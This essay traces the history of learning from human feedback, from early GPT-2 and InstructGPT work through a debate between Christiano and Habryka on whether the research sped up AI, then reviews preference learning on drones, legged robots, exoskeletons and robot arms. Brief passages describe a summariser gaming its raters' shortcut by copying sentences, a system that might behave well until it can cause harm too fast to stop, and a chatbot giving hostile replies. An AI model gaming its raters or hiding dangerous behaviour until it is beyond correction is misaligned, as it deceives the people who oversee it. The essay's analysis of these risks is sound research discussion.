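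That team published its first results the following year in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They replaced the robot's policy with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and the video clips with passages of text. A person read an opening and picked the best of four continuations. Offering several continuations per opening yielded more information for the effort of reading it. The team trained the reward model on these choices using a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

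The main addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $x$ is the opening, $y$ the continuation and $r$ the reward model's score, the policy trained on

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the original and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A continuation that the new model produces ten times as often as the original did loses about $2.3\beta$. The raters judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The simulated robots had no equivalent, since they started from an untrained policy with nothing worth preserving.

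After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. A model trained on 60,000 choices to summarise articles mostly copied whole sentences from them, and raters preferred its summaries to ones people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the model had learned to suit the raters' shortcut, which is a problem for a method meant to convey what people really want.

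OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that the method came from work on simple simulated robots and Atari games. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, and the team trained InstructGPT on the examples and rankings. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-sized GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

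The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it wrote about a quarter fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but without that request it was no better. When asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. The training had largely made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

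Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This is good news for anyone who wants companies to spend money on alignment, but it is also what the critics fear, because an alignment team had found a cheap way to improve a commercial product.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained partly with human feedback, in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. The robot experiments may therefore have had their largest effect on capabilities outside robotics. It is less clear how much credit or blame they deserve. They showed that a deep network could learn from a practical number of human comparisons, and some of the same people went on to apply the method to language models. But the language results also depended on GPT-2 and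 GPT-3, which did not come out of the robot work.

### Simple methods first

Christiano still defends this research. He thinks the simplest plausible alignment strategies have people evaluate an AI system's actions by their expected consequences and train the system to take actions that score well. He expects simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. Before 2017, however, most machine learning researchers he talked to rejected the strategy because they thought human evaluations were too expensive, so they had no interest in the problems that would come later.

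Showing that the basic method worked was meant to enable research on those later problems. It is hard to persuade people to work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has built, and hard to test whether the flaw is real. Recursive reward modelling and related proposals also use the same components, especially a reward learned from an expensive judge. Christiano thinks that researchers who avoid everything that might make AI useful would get little practice at making ideas work.

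This argument justifies feedback research by what it leads to, so Christiano does not think that improving feedback methods is automatically alignment research or necessarily good on balance. He wants each project to show that it helps with an important failure. The work he favours includes training systems to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the answer, preventing failures too rare to appear in the training data, and producing small examples of dangerous behaviour to study. Getting a simulated Hopper to flip after 50 comparisons instead of 900 would not obviously qualify, although reducing the human effort spent on judgments would help with some of those projects.

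The defence also depends on the later work being ready in time to benefit from the head start. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected methods in which AI systems debate or break down problems to become interesting on fairly small models, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas that suited smaller models. Christiano calls this the most compelling argument that the work did not have much impact, and it weakens his case more than the usual complaints about commercial use.

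### A household robot that nobody would buy

The critics' case rests on the idea of a capability externality, an advance in what AI can do that arises as a side effect of safety research. For example, a cleaning robot that occasionally injures a baby has an alignment problem and is also impossible to sell. Solving the problem would make the robot safer and open a market for it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that such a robot would seriously hurt someone in one of every 100 homes each year. No company sells it, so it hurts nobody. Feedback training then reduces the risk to one home in 100,000, and ten million households buy one. Each robot is a thousand times safer, but the number of injuries rises from zero to 100 a year. The benefit of ten million clean homes may well justify those injuries, and most useful machines involve a similar trade-off.

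The argument becomes more worrying when the profits pay for more powerful AI. If the danger falls steadily as safety research accumulates, the research does some good even when it speeds up deployment. But a system might look safe in every test until it is capable enough to do something catastrophic. In that case, fixing small failures removes the warnings that would have kept it off the market. Companies may also accept more risk than is good for society, because they bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

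The same example can be reassuring. If nobody will buy a robot that hurts people, companies have a strong commercial reason to solve that part of the alignment problem before they sell anything. The right reading depends on whether the failures that put off customers resemble the ones that would cause a catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a child and one that resists being switched off may need quite different fixes.

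Christiano doubts that leaving visible failures in place would make developers look for deeper solutions. He argues that without RLHF they would try many other hacks, and that they could adopt RLHF later anyway. He also points out that researchers who want to study what goes wrong can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak human oversight. This is a fairly good reply for chatbots, where companies had other ways to patch bad answers. It does not answer the household-robot argument, which would also apply to the other hacks if they made the product good enough to sell.

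### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's essay appeared, estimated in the comments that the harm from ChatGPT was equivalent to about \$10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, on top of the gains from GPT-3. He wrote that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and increased OpenAI's valuation, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF.

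Christiano at first found the figure totally unreasonable and asked how it fitted with everything else that affects investment. Habryka then broke it down. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023, broadly defined, was between \$200 billion and \$500 billion, that it varied by about 50% depending on conditions, and that half of the variation came from how well products did:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (\$200\text{ to }500\text{ billion}) = \$50\text{ to }125\text{ billion}.$$

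ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that product-related variation, which Habryka thought plausible because it was by far the biggest AI product in years. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and said he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

He also pointed out an error in his own objection. He had complained that effects of this size would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment, but when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by \$100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by \$10 billion, since $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. A \$10 billion effect is therefore less extraordinary than it sounds.

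What matters for safety is how much sooner very powerful AI arrives, because that is the time people lose for preparing. The two men gave the following estimates:

| Who estimated it | What they were estimating | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in a footnote | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, replying to Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
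| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of a few days comes from his guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that four-year period. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, with perhaps three to five times the effect per dollar. He also worried about large companies entering the race, which he expected to make regulation harder.

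The table makes Christiano and Habryka look further apart than they were, because the first row covers one person's work and the other two cover a product launch. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be four to eight weeks by his numbers. The 2017 robot paper could account for only part of that. Christiano described his footnote as a wild guess, and the other estimates are not much firmer.

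### How much of ChatGPT was due to feedback

Christiano's estimate was low mainly because he thought RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently offered developers two similar models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model, and he had seen comparisons suggesting that the difference was real but modest. He credited ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk to ordinary users and making it easy to try, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

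Habryka's best evidence came a few weeks later, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka believed, from another commenter's reconstruction, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney was also connected to live search results, which users tried to manipulate. Sydney is weak evidence about what careful imitation could have achieved.

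Ouyang and colleagues provided better evidence. About 73% of the time, their contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on human-written answers. That gain is not negligible, but it measures how often people preferred an answer, not how many would pay for the product. One commenter suggested that RLHF matters less for producing good answers than for avoiding terrible ones. If so, comparisons of typical answers understate its commercial value, because one terrible answer can embarrass a large company. Christiano probably underestimated how much feedback mattered for turning language models into products, but Habryka's claim that it was the only substantial difference from GPT-3 also went too far, because the underlying model had improved as well.

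### If others would have done it anyway

Another defence is that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. One rough guess is that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would accelerate progress by less than 1%. That average is a sensible starting point, but technical advances vary enormously in importance, and RLHF may be an exception. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can override the general expectation.

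He also thinks somebody else would have developed RLHF. The idea was not unique to OpenAI. The 2017 paper cites research on learning from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011, and it follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and others. In language research, Ziegler and colleagues cite other groups' use of human evaluations in translation and dialogue, and a separate team learned a reward for summaries from human judgments at the same time.

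But having the idea is different from building it into a leading language model. Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Other companies would surely have built their own pipelines eventually, but the exchange does not establish whether the delay would have been months or years.

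If others would soon have done the same feedback research, it caused little harm but also brought little benefit. Its proponents therefore can't claim that it mattered a great deal while dismissing its commercial effects as inevitable. Habryka recalled that, before ChatGPT, people defending RLHF had argued that their work made a real difference and probably wouldn't happen otherwise. He felt that they had since changed their position.

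The work could have mattered for safety and still had a small externality, but only under certain conditions. Christiano says he always expected RLHF to happen eventually, and that doing it early let researchers start sooner on the next problem and steered the field towards a cleaner method. OpenAI was doing it before it had much commercial importance. Both claims could hold if, for example, safety researchers gained three years on the harder problems while products gained only three months, because the models were too weak to sell for most of that time. But Christiano's own account counts against this, because the follow-up research also needed bigger models. For much of the period, the head start was therefore of limited use to both safety researchers and product developers.

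Credit of this kind is also hard to divide. If a company could not have existed without both of its founders, each can be credited with its whole value, and the credit adds up to twice what the company is worth. RLHF, GPT-3 and the decision to release a free chatbot may all have been necessary for what happened in late 2022, so each could be responsible for most of the effect without making the others less responsible. Anthropic had earlier trained a similar assistant and used it for research without launching it publicly, which suggests that the release decision deserves much of any blame.

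### Slower now, faster later

Christiano also doubts that holding back RLHF would have gained much useful time. He thinks people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would have risen more abruptly once they realised their mistake. He would prefer powerful AI to arrive when a training run costs \$10 billion rather than \$1 billion, because companies can increase spending faster from a low base. He also expects most of the effective safety research to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so an early delay is worth less than a later one. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

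ChatGPT's reception partly fits the catch-up argument, since much of its ability already existed in models that the public had ignored, and attention arrived all at once. This shows that people can be slow to notice progress, but not that an earlier surprise is safer than a later one. Governments might use a few extra years of slow progress to agree on rules. The argument would also justify almost any acceleration, including work with no safety purpose, so anyone who uses it has to explain why the particular research was worth doing. Christiano does give a reason, but it depends on whether the basic method helped anyone solve the harder problems.

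### Externalities and opportunity costs in 2026

Some safety researchers want a simple rule against work that raises general capabilities. They would count research as safety research only if it improved some measure of safety without also improving general performance. The alternative is to weigh the two effects:

$$\text{net value} = S - X \cdot A,$$

where $S$ is the safety progress, $A$ is the acceleration of AI and $X$ is how bad a unit of acceleration is. Compare a project with one unit of safety progress and no acceleration to another with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration. The rule selects the first. Weighing selects the second unless $X$ is more than nine. Defenders of the rule reply that nobody knows $X$, and that researchers at competing companies will be tempted to choose a convenient value. Their worry is reasonable, but a strict rule would also exclude most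 work on reliability, since unreliable systems are hard to sell.

By 2026, AI companies routinely used human feedback, and the argument had moved on to whether safety researchers should make AI better at philosophy and other reasoning that has no checkable answer. Proponents hoped that such systems could help with alignment research. Opponents cited RLHF as a standard example of an attempt at alignment that accidentally improved general capabilities. They doubted that a technique for drawing out one skill would affect only that skill. They also pointed out that some safety efforts, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development or working out ways to verify how others use their computing power, mainly need time.

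The opponents also saw a tension between two of the proponents' claims. Proponents thought the reasoning skills useful for safety would be easy to improve, because companies had neglected them. They also thought improving these skills was unlikely to speed up AI in general, because companies had already found the easy improvements there. Both claims are hard to believe if the skills useful for safety overlap heavily with general ones. One answer was that the overlap can be small. For example, a speaker of Ainu, an endangered language of northern Japan, could make a model much better at Ainu without making it much better at reasoning.

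Proponents gave more weight to what else a researcher could be doing. They argued that when companies are already spending heavily on an ability, an outside researcher who works on it does little harm but also little good, and could be working on something the companies neglect. Proponents were more concerned about dangerous abilities that no company was deliberately building, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to control an AI system.

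This reasoning gives different answers for feedback research at different times. In 2017 few people were trying to make human feedback work with deep networks, so a small team could have a large effect, good or bad. Companies will probably now find slightly cheaper ways to collect comparisons for chatbots on their own. A method for noticing when a system has learned to fool its raters may be less profitable and more neglected, and it is closer to what Christiano asked for in his caveat.

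### Which arguments carry over to robots

The argument about deployment applies more directly to robots than to chatbots. A home robot that sometimes crushes fingers can't be a popular product, even though a chatbot with a bad habit can. Feedback that removed such faults could therefore create a market for a robot that could already do its chores. Amodei and colleagues noted that systems with direct control over the physical world can cause harm that people can't necessarily correct. Two separate questions are whether comparisons make robots less harmful and what happens when an owner wants a robot to do harm.

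Habryka's \$10 billion argument applies less well to robotics. ChatGPT reached its users through web browsers they already had, but somebody has to build, deliver and repair each robot, so even a dramatic improvement in learning would spread more slowly. A sudden catch-up after years of restraint is also less likely, at least until millions of capable robots are in use and a software update could improve all of them at once.

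A lack of data also limits what feedback can do in robotics. GPT-3 had learned a great deal from text on the internet, so a small amount of further training could bring out abilities it already had. The simulated robots of 2017 started with no skills, and everyday tasks such as wiping a table don't normally leave records of joint commands that a robot could learn from. Vision-language-action models, such as the one that made espresso in work by Amin and his colleagues, narrow this gap, and feedback may have larger effects as these models improve. But trial and error on a physical machine remains slow and risky.

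The claim that others would have done feedback research anyway is stronger in robotics than in language. Researchers were using human feedback to train the controller of a prosthetic limb in 2011, six years before the OpenAI experiments. If one robotics group stopped this research today, many others would continue it.

Robots are less suitable for the research that Christiano hoped RLHF would lead to. The hardest problem he describes is how to train a system whose work people can't judge, but most people can judge a robot task such as cleaning a table. Robots are better suited to studying dangerous exploration and mistakes by raters who can't see something outside the camera's view. Feedback research on robots is also less likely to spill over into general AI than it was in 2017, because companies that build language models now have their own large feedback teams and probably have little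 to learn from more work on simulated walking.

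## Results on physical machines: drones, legged robots, exoskeletons and robot arms

Both sides of that dispute assume that human comparisons make machines more useful. Only a few groups have tried comparisons on real robots instead of simulated ones. Some of their robots learned a new behaviour, some did a familiar task faster, more carefully or more reliably, and others were adapted to one person, who may want something quite different from the next user. Only the new behaviours bear directly on whether comparisons extend what robots can learn.

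### Drones

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in a simulator to fly a four-rotor drone through consecutive powerloops, which are vertical circles with the drone upside down at the top. They then ran the policy on a real 220-gram drone without further training.

The researchers first wrote a reward by hand. It increases with speed along a target circle, up to a limit, and decreases for drifting out of the circle's plane and for jerky commands that might damage the hardware. They used this reward to train a baseline policy and to generate synthetic preferences for testing their own method, REC.

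The 2017 algorithm used disagreement among its reward models only to decide which clips to show people. REC also uses disagreement to decide how much to trust a predicted reward. Five networks score every moment of a flight. Their average is the best estimate, and the standard deviation of their scores indicates how uncertain that estimate is. Over a whole clip the averages add up, and so do the squares of the standard deviations, provided that errors at different moments are independent. If two clips have total scores $m_1$ and $m_2$ with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ is

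$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$.

The Bradley-Terry formula gave a 73% preference for the higher-scoring of two clips with totals of 3.0 and 2.0. The new formula gives 92% if both standard deviations are 0.5 but 64% if both are 2, because it gives the same gap less weight when the networks disagree more.

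If the five networks agree exactly, the formula gives the higher-scoring clip a 100% chance of winning, however small the gap. Merk and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the average standard deviation per step towards 0.05. The formula also assumes that errors are independent across steps, which is doubtful because a network that overrates one moment of a loop probably overrates the next. Over 64 steps, a standard deviation of 0.05 per step becomes 0.4 for the clip if the errors are independent, but 3.2 if they are perfectly correlated. The reward model is therefore probably overconfident about whole clips.

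REC also adds a random bonus to the drone's reward. The bonus tends to be larger where the networks disagree, so the drone tries manoeuvres that are more useful for training the reward model. Before each retraining, the program tests every network on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from scratch, which keeps the five networks from becoming too alike.

The table gives the results for 1,000 synthetic preferences. Each score is measured with the hand-written reward and averaged over three training runs. The standard preference method is the updated version of the 2017 algorithm, and the rows below it add REC's parts one at a time.

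| Training method | Average best score | Standard deviation | Share of the hand-written reward's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432.4 | 190.8 | 100% |
| Standard preference method | 238.9 | 157.5 | 55.2% |
| With the uncertainty formula | 281.0 | 187.4 | 65.0% |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 153.9 | 174.2 | 35.6% |
| With restarts as well (full REC) | 382.4 | 80.8 | 88.4% |

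The spread is wide because drones often failed to get past an initial half-flip. The gap between REC and the standard method is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so luck could plausibly explain it. The exploration bonus had helped on a simulated walking robot, but it worsened the drone's score until the researchers added restarts. Three runs are too few to tell which parts of the method work.

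As with the benchmark scores in *B-Pref*, the 88.4% figure, even if precise, could not show that learning from comparisons is better than using a hand-written reward, because the 1,000 answers and the flight scores both came from that reward. A policy that people preferred but that earned fewer points would have counted as worse.

To test whether the hand-written reward matched a person's preferences, Merk and colleagues had one annotator compare 1,064 pairs of clips. The annotator could not decide on 64 pairs and called another 76 ties. On the remaining 924, the annotator preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

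Unlike the 88.4%, this figure is evidence that the formula misses something a person cares about. Careless answers are a poor explanation for the disagreement, because an annotator who wanted exactly what the formula rewards but answered at random 10% of the time would still have agreed with it 95% of the time. Close calls may explain some of it, since the program was designed to choose many pairs on which its networks disagreed. Merk and colleagues think the formula fails to capture qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but only one person gave answers, so the disagreement could reflect that person's taste rather than a flaw in the formula, and no independent viewers compared the finished flights.

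The annotator is not always a better judge than the hand-written reward. The reward penalises jerky commands, which are as hard to see in a video as the joint torques of the 2017 robots. A loop may also look better from one camera angle than from another.

On the real drone, the policy trained with human answers flew continuous powerloops, as did the policies trained with the hand-written reward, the standard preference method and REC with synthetic answers. Comparisons can therefore produce a policy good enough for a fast physical machine, but the hand-written reward was also enough for this manoeuvre, and the real flights give no reason to prefer REC to the standard method.

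The researchers then taught the drone a vertical figure-eight, made of two joined loops, using only human comparisons and without changing any of the method's settings. The real drone flew it successfully. Nobody had written a reward for this manoeuvre, so it is the best example here of a person teaching a physical machine a new behaviour through comparisons. An engineer could probably write one by extending the powerloop formula to two circles and switching between them where they meet, but Merk and colleagues don't report trying this. Demonstrations might also have worked, since skilled pilots fly loops by remote control. Like the Hopper's backflip, the figure-eight is evidence that comparisons are a convenient way to teach a trick, but not that other methods would have failed.

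### Legged robots

A walking robot has to move at the commanded speed, stay upright and avoid stumbling. If one clip shows a faster robot and another a steadier one, a single preference doesn't show why that clip was chosen. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, therefore collected three judgments for each pair of clips, on velocity, stability and smoothness. A reward model with three outputs learned to score each criterion separately. The researchers added the scores with weights of 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability and either 0.1 or 0.25 for smoothness, depending on the terrain. At each step, the robot's reward was the change in this total from the previous step.

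In *MAPL*, a language model, GPT-5-mini, made all the judgments instead of people. It received data sampled from each attempt and picked a winner on each quality, and the researchers took the majority answer from several replies. The robot was a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged machine. *MAPL* therefore provides evidence about how to ask for comparisons, but not about what people can teach a physical robot.

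Asking separate questions seems to help. Chen and colleagues compared the language model's answers on 100 pairs with an expert-designed reward. The model's single overall judgments matched the expert's reward 63% of the time. With a separate prompt for each quality, its judgments matched the corresponding part of that reward 88% of the time for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. Some of the improvement may come from each quality being easier to judge on its own than all of them together.

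The researchers trained robots on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, using 500 pairs for each reward model and five training runs. The robots followed speed commands about as well as robots trained on the expert's reward, and better on some terrains. A baseline that learned from single overall verdicts did not learn to walk usefully. A robot trained only on the velocity judgments hardly walked, and training on all three qualities scored nearly twice as high as training on the best two.

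The expert's reward already taught the robot to walk. Chen and colleagues wanted to spare the expert's labour, and they succeeded only in part. They still chose the weights by hand and gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles. Much of the reward design also remains in their English prompts, which specify that the robot's body should stay close to a given height and that avoiding stumbles matters more than smooth commands.

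In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025), a language model wrote candidate reward functions for expressive movement styles in a four-legged robot, and human users then compared the resulting behaviours. Merk and colleagues list the project among the few uses of comparisons on real robots. The mean squared error against a known target reward was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 for comparisons alone and 0.821 for the language model alone.

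The method needed as few as four questions, each a choice between two clips. Four such choices can distinguish at most 16 possibilities, so the language model must supply most of the detail. The user's choices adapt the robot's style to their taste rather than giving it a new ability to walk.

### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to help them walk. Engineers can measure how it moves each leg, but they have to ask the wearer whether it is comfortable.

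A group at Caltech used wearers' preferences to tune the gait of Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that Wandercraft built for people with impaired mobility. The group's early method adjusted only one or two features of the walk. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended it to six: the length, duration, width and height of each step, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Ten settings for each feature would make a million gaits, too many for anyone to try. The algorithm therefore considered only the gaits on a random line through the best one found so far, along with those the wearer had already tried, and picked one that might plausibly be the best. The wearer walked with it, compared it with the previous gait, and could also suggest a change, such as a longer step.

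Six able-bodied volunteers each tried 30 gaits in about an hour. Each then compared the gait that the algorithm rated highest with four random ones, without knowing that this was a test. The volunteers preferred the algorithm's choice in 20 of 24 comparisons. Four people chose it every time, but one chose it only once. A random gait is a weak baseline because it involves no tuning, so the result does not show that the algorithm did better than an experienced technician would have.

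*User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) reports a similar result for four settings of an ankle exoskeleton. The algorithm started from a network trained on earlier preference data, and each wearer answered fewer than 50 questions. The 13 participants preferred the tuned settings to random ones 88% of the time.

Comfort is the clearest case of a goal that only a person can judge. A program can time how long a robot takes to fold a pair of shorts, and a stranger can usually see whether a table is clean, but nobody watching a video can feel a strap digging into someone's hip or a push that comes slightly too early. Some engineers adjust exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer spends on walking. Tucker and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't suit Atalante, which does the walking itself, and they knew of no other measurement that reliably matched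 comfort. Engineers could only check a new measurement by asking wearers.

Exoskeleton wearers also differ in the steps they prefer. Tucker and colleagues tested how well several formulas predicted the volunteers' choices. One formula, which favours steps in which momentum carries the body forward, correctly predicted every choice by one volunteer but only an eighth of the choices by another. The second volunteer's choices all fitted an opposing formula, which favours keeping the body's weight close above the point of support. These results rest on a handful of comparisons per person, but they suggest that no single comfort reward would suit everyone.

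The more recent *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) needed fewer answers, learning each person's preferences from 12 comparisons. It used eWalk, a 5-kilogram device that helps each hip swing the leg backwards and forwards. The algorithm adjusted the strength of the help in each direction, when it peaked and how gradually it built up. For each comparison, the eight healthy volunteers walked on a treadmill for 20 seconds with one setting, 5 seconds with no help and 20 seconds with another setting, then said which setting they preferred. The 12 comparisons took nine minutes of walking, plus pauses.

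The eight volunteers preferred different settings, especially for how gradually the assistance built up, but all of them liked the backward push to peak early in the stride. They also tended to choose settings in which the motors worked less against their leg movements, so sensor data might eventually predict part of what people find comfortable.

Ramella and colleagues then tested each preferred setting against altered versions of itself. Most volunteers stuck with their original choice, but four of the eight did not when the alteration changed how gradually the help built up. The researchers suggest that people notice the build-up less once the strength and timing of the peak are right. The reward model may also have been too simple. It was a weighted sum of the six settings, which can represent a preference for slower or faster build-up but not for something in between.

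Tuning six settings is a much smaller problem than learning a policy. eWalk's controller already tracked the wearer's stride and applied help at the right phase, and the comparisons only adjusted settings within ranges the researchers had chosen for comfort. The Zurich drone's policy turns 19 numbers into four commands and has about 20,000 adjustable weights, and most combinations of those weights would not keep a drone in the air. This difference in size is why 12 answers can be enough for an exoskeleton, while the drone's annotator gave 1,000. The exoskeleton studies strongly support the premise that some rewards cannot be written in advance, but they do not show that comparisons can teach a machine to walk.

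### Robot arms

It can be hard to say which of two robot attempts is better overall. For example, in one recording a robot might use a spatula to serve toast but drop it, and in another it might get the toast onto the plate with its bare gripper, which is unhygienic. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask people which attempt is better on each of several named qualities, such as speed or care. The researchers chose the qualities in advance for some tasks, but for the toast task annotators wrote their own and came up with 41 different labels.

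The method has four steps:

1. An annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and picks a winner for each quality, or calls it a tie.
2. A reward model, built on a pretrained network that handles both images and text, learns to predict these answers. It receives the images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", and training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately.
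3. The reward model scores every recording on every quality. The policy, a vision-language-action model, learns to imitate each recording with its scores written into the instruction, for example "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: -2.1". The numbers count standard deviations above or below the average recording.
4. Operators write high scores into the instruction when they run the robot. Annotators can then judge the new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

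Amin and colleagues had used a similar instruction for their espresso robot, but with a single positive or negative label. With several scores, an operator can ask for a careful attempt without also asking for a fast one. The reward model takes the names of the qualities as text, so it can also use what it learned about "fast" when an annotator writes "efficient".

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real arm and two in simulation. The table shows how often the real arm succeeded in 20 attempts per method on each task. Each pair yields several answers about named qualities but only one overall preference, so the researchers collected extra pairs for the version that learned from overall preferences, to give it a similar number of answers. Fully matching the number was impractical for the shorts task.

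| Real task | Pairs judged on named qualities | Named qualities | One overall preference | Imitating successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Serving toast | 295 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube into a chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | | 75% | 34% | 37% |

Torne and colleagues report a gain of 38 percentage points on the real arm, from 37% to 75%. Over 80 attempts per method, this is far too large to be luck. Just as important, single overall preferences, the kind of comparison that Christiano and colleagues introduced, did no better than copying successful attempts. More detailed questions made comparisons worthwhile on these tasks. The real-arm tests did not include the stronger method for learning from success labels that Amin and colleagues developed.

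Annotators answered each question about a named quality roughly 1.85 times as fast as they gave an overall preference, because they watched the videos once and then answered several questions. Five answers about one pair would still take around 2.7 times as long as a single overall answer, so the method saves time only if the extra detail is useful.

The results were less clear in simulation. One simulated task was to put bread and a can into the correct boxes in the right order without dropping them. Using named qualities led to 84% success and using single preferences led to 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers averaged the scores for the named qualities and used the average to decide how strongly to imitate each recording, success fell to 18%. In this task, how the policy used the scores affected success far more than how many questions people answered.

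The other simulated task was to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy trained on named qualities succeeded every time and took about 35% less time than policies trained on single preferences. It combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the destination of the right-peg ones, a modest form of new behaviour that nobody has yet shown on a real arm.

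On the real arm, the gain was mainly in quality. Operators had already recorded 100 to 148 demonstrations each of setting the table, serving toast and folding shorts, so people could perform these tasks with the robot. Robots that imitated the successful attempts often put the plates in the right places but dropped them instead of setting them down. Three of the four researchers helped collect the robot data and preferences, so it would be useful to repeat the test with judges from outside the project.

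In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to get a robot arm to behave in ways it never had before. When no attempt shows the behaviour a user wants, the user can choose the attempts that come closest, train the robot on those, and choose again from the next batch. In each round, the real robot made 30 or 50 attempts, and the method kept the best 40%.

The policy learns to act in two modes. Its ordinary mode imitates all the successful attempts collected so far, and its preferred mode imitates only the selected ones. The robot then acts on an exaggerated version of the difference,

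$$v = v_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,(v_{\text{preferred}} - v_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

where $v$ is the network's output as it composes an action and $w$ is 5. If the ordinary mode gives 10 and the preferred mode gives 11, the result is 15. Plain imitation of the selected attempts would stay near 11, which is why it rarely gets far beyond existing behaviour. For an idealised version of the method, Rho and colleagues proved that increasing $w$ never makes the average attempt less preferred. The practical version has no such guarantee, because its ordinary mode also learns from earlier rounds.

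The researchers tested three goals on a real arm that picked up a cube and put it on a plate. After 150 attempts, the height to which the arm carried the cube rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. Another 150 attempts, judged on speed, cut the time for the task from 19.8 seconds to 10.8. When the goal was to throw the cube, the distance increased by a factor of about 4.5. The robot still succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in most rounds. These label counts are not comparable with those for pairs of clips, because choosing the best 20 of 50 attempts implies that each of the 20 beats each of the other 30, or 600 comparisons.

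The high carry and the throw were new to this policy, but teaching them hardly required human judgment. A program can measure height, time and distance, and in the simulated experiments a program did the ranking. An engineer could write any of these rewards in a line or two, and an operator could demonstrate a higher carry. *PrefPI* adds evidence that rankings can teach a robot behavior well outside its training data, which would matter more for a goal that is harder to measure.

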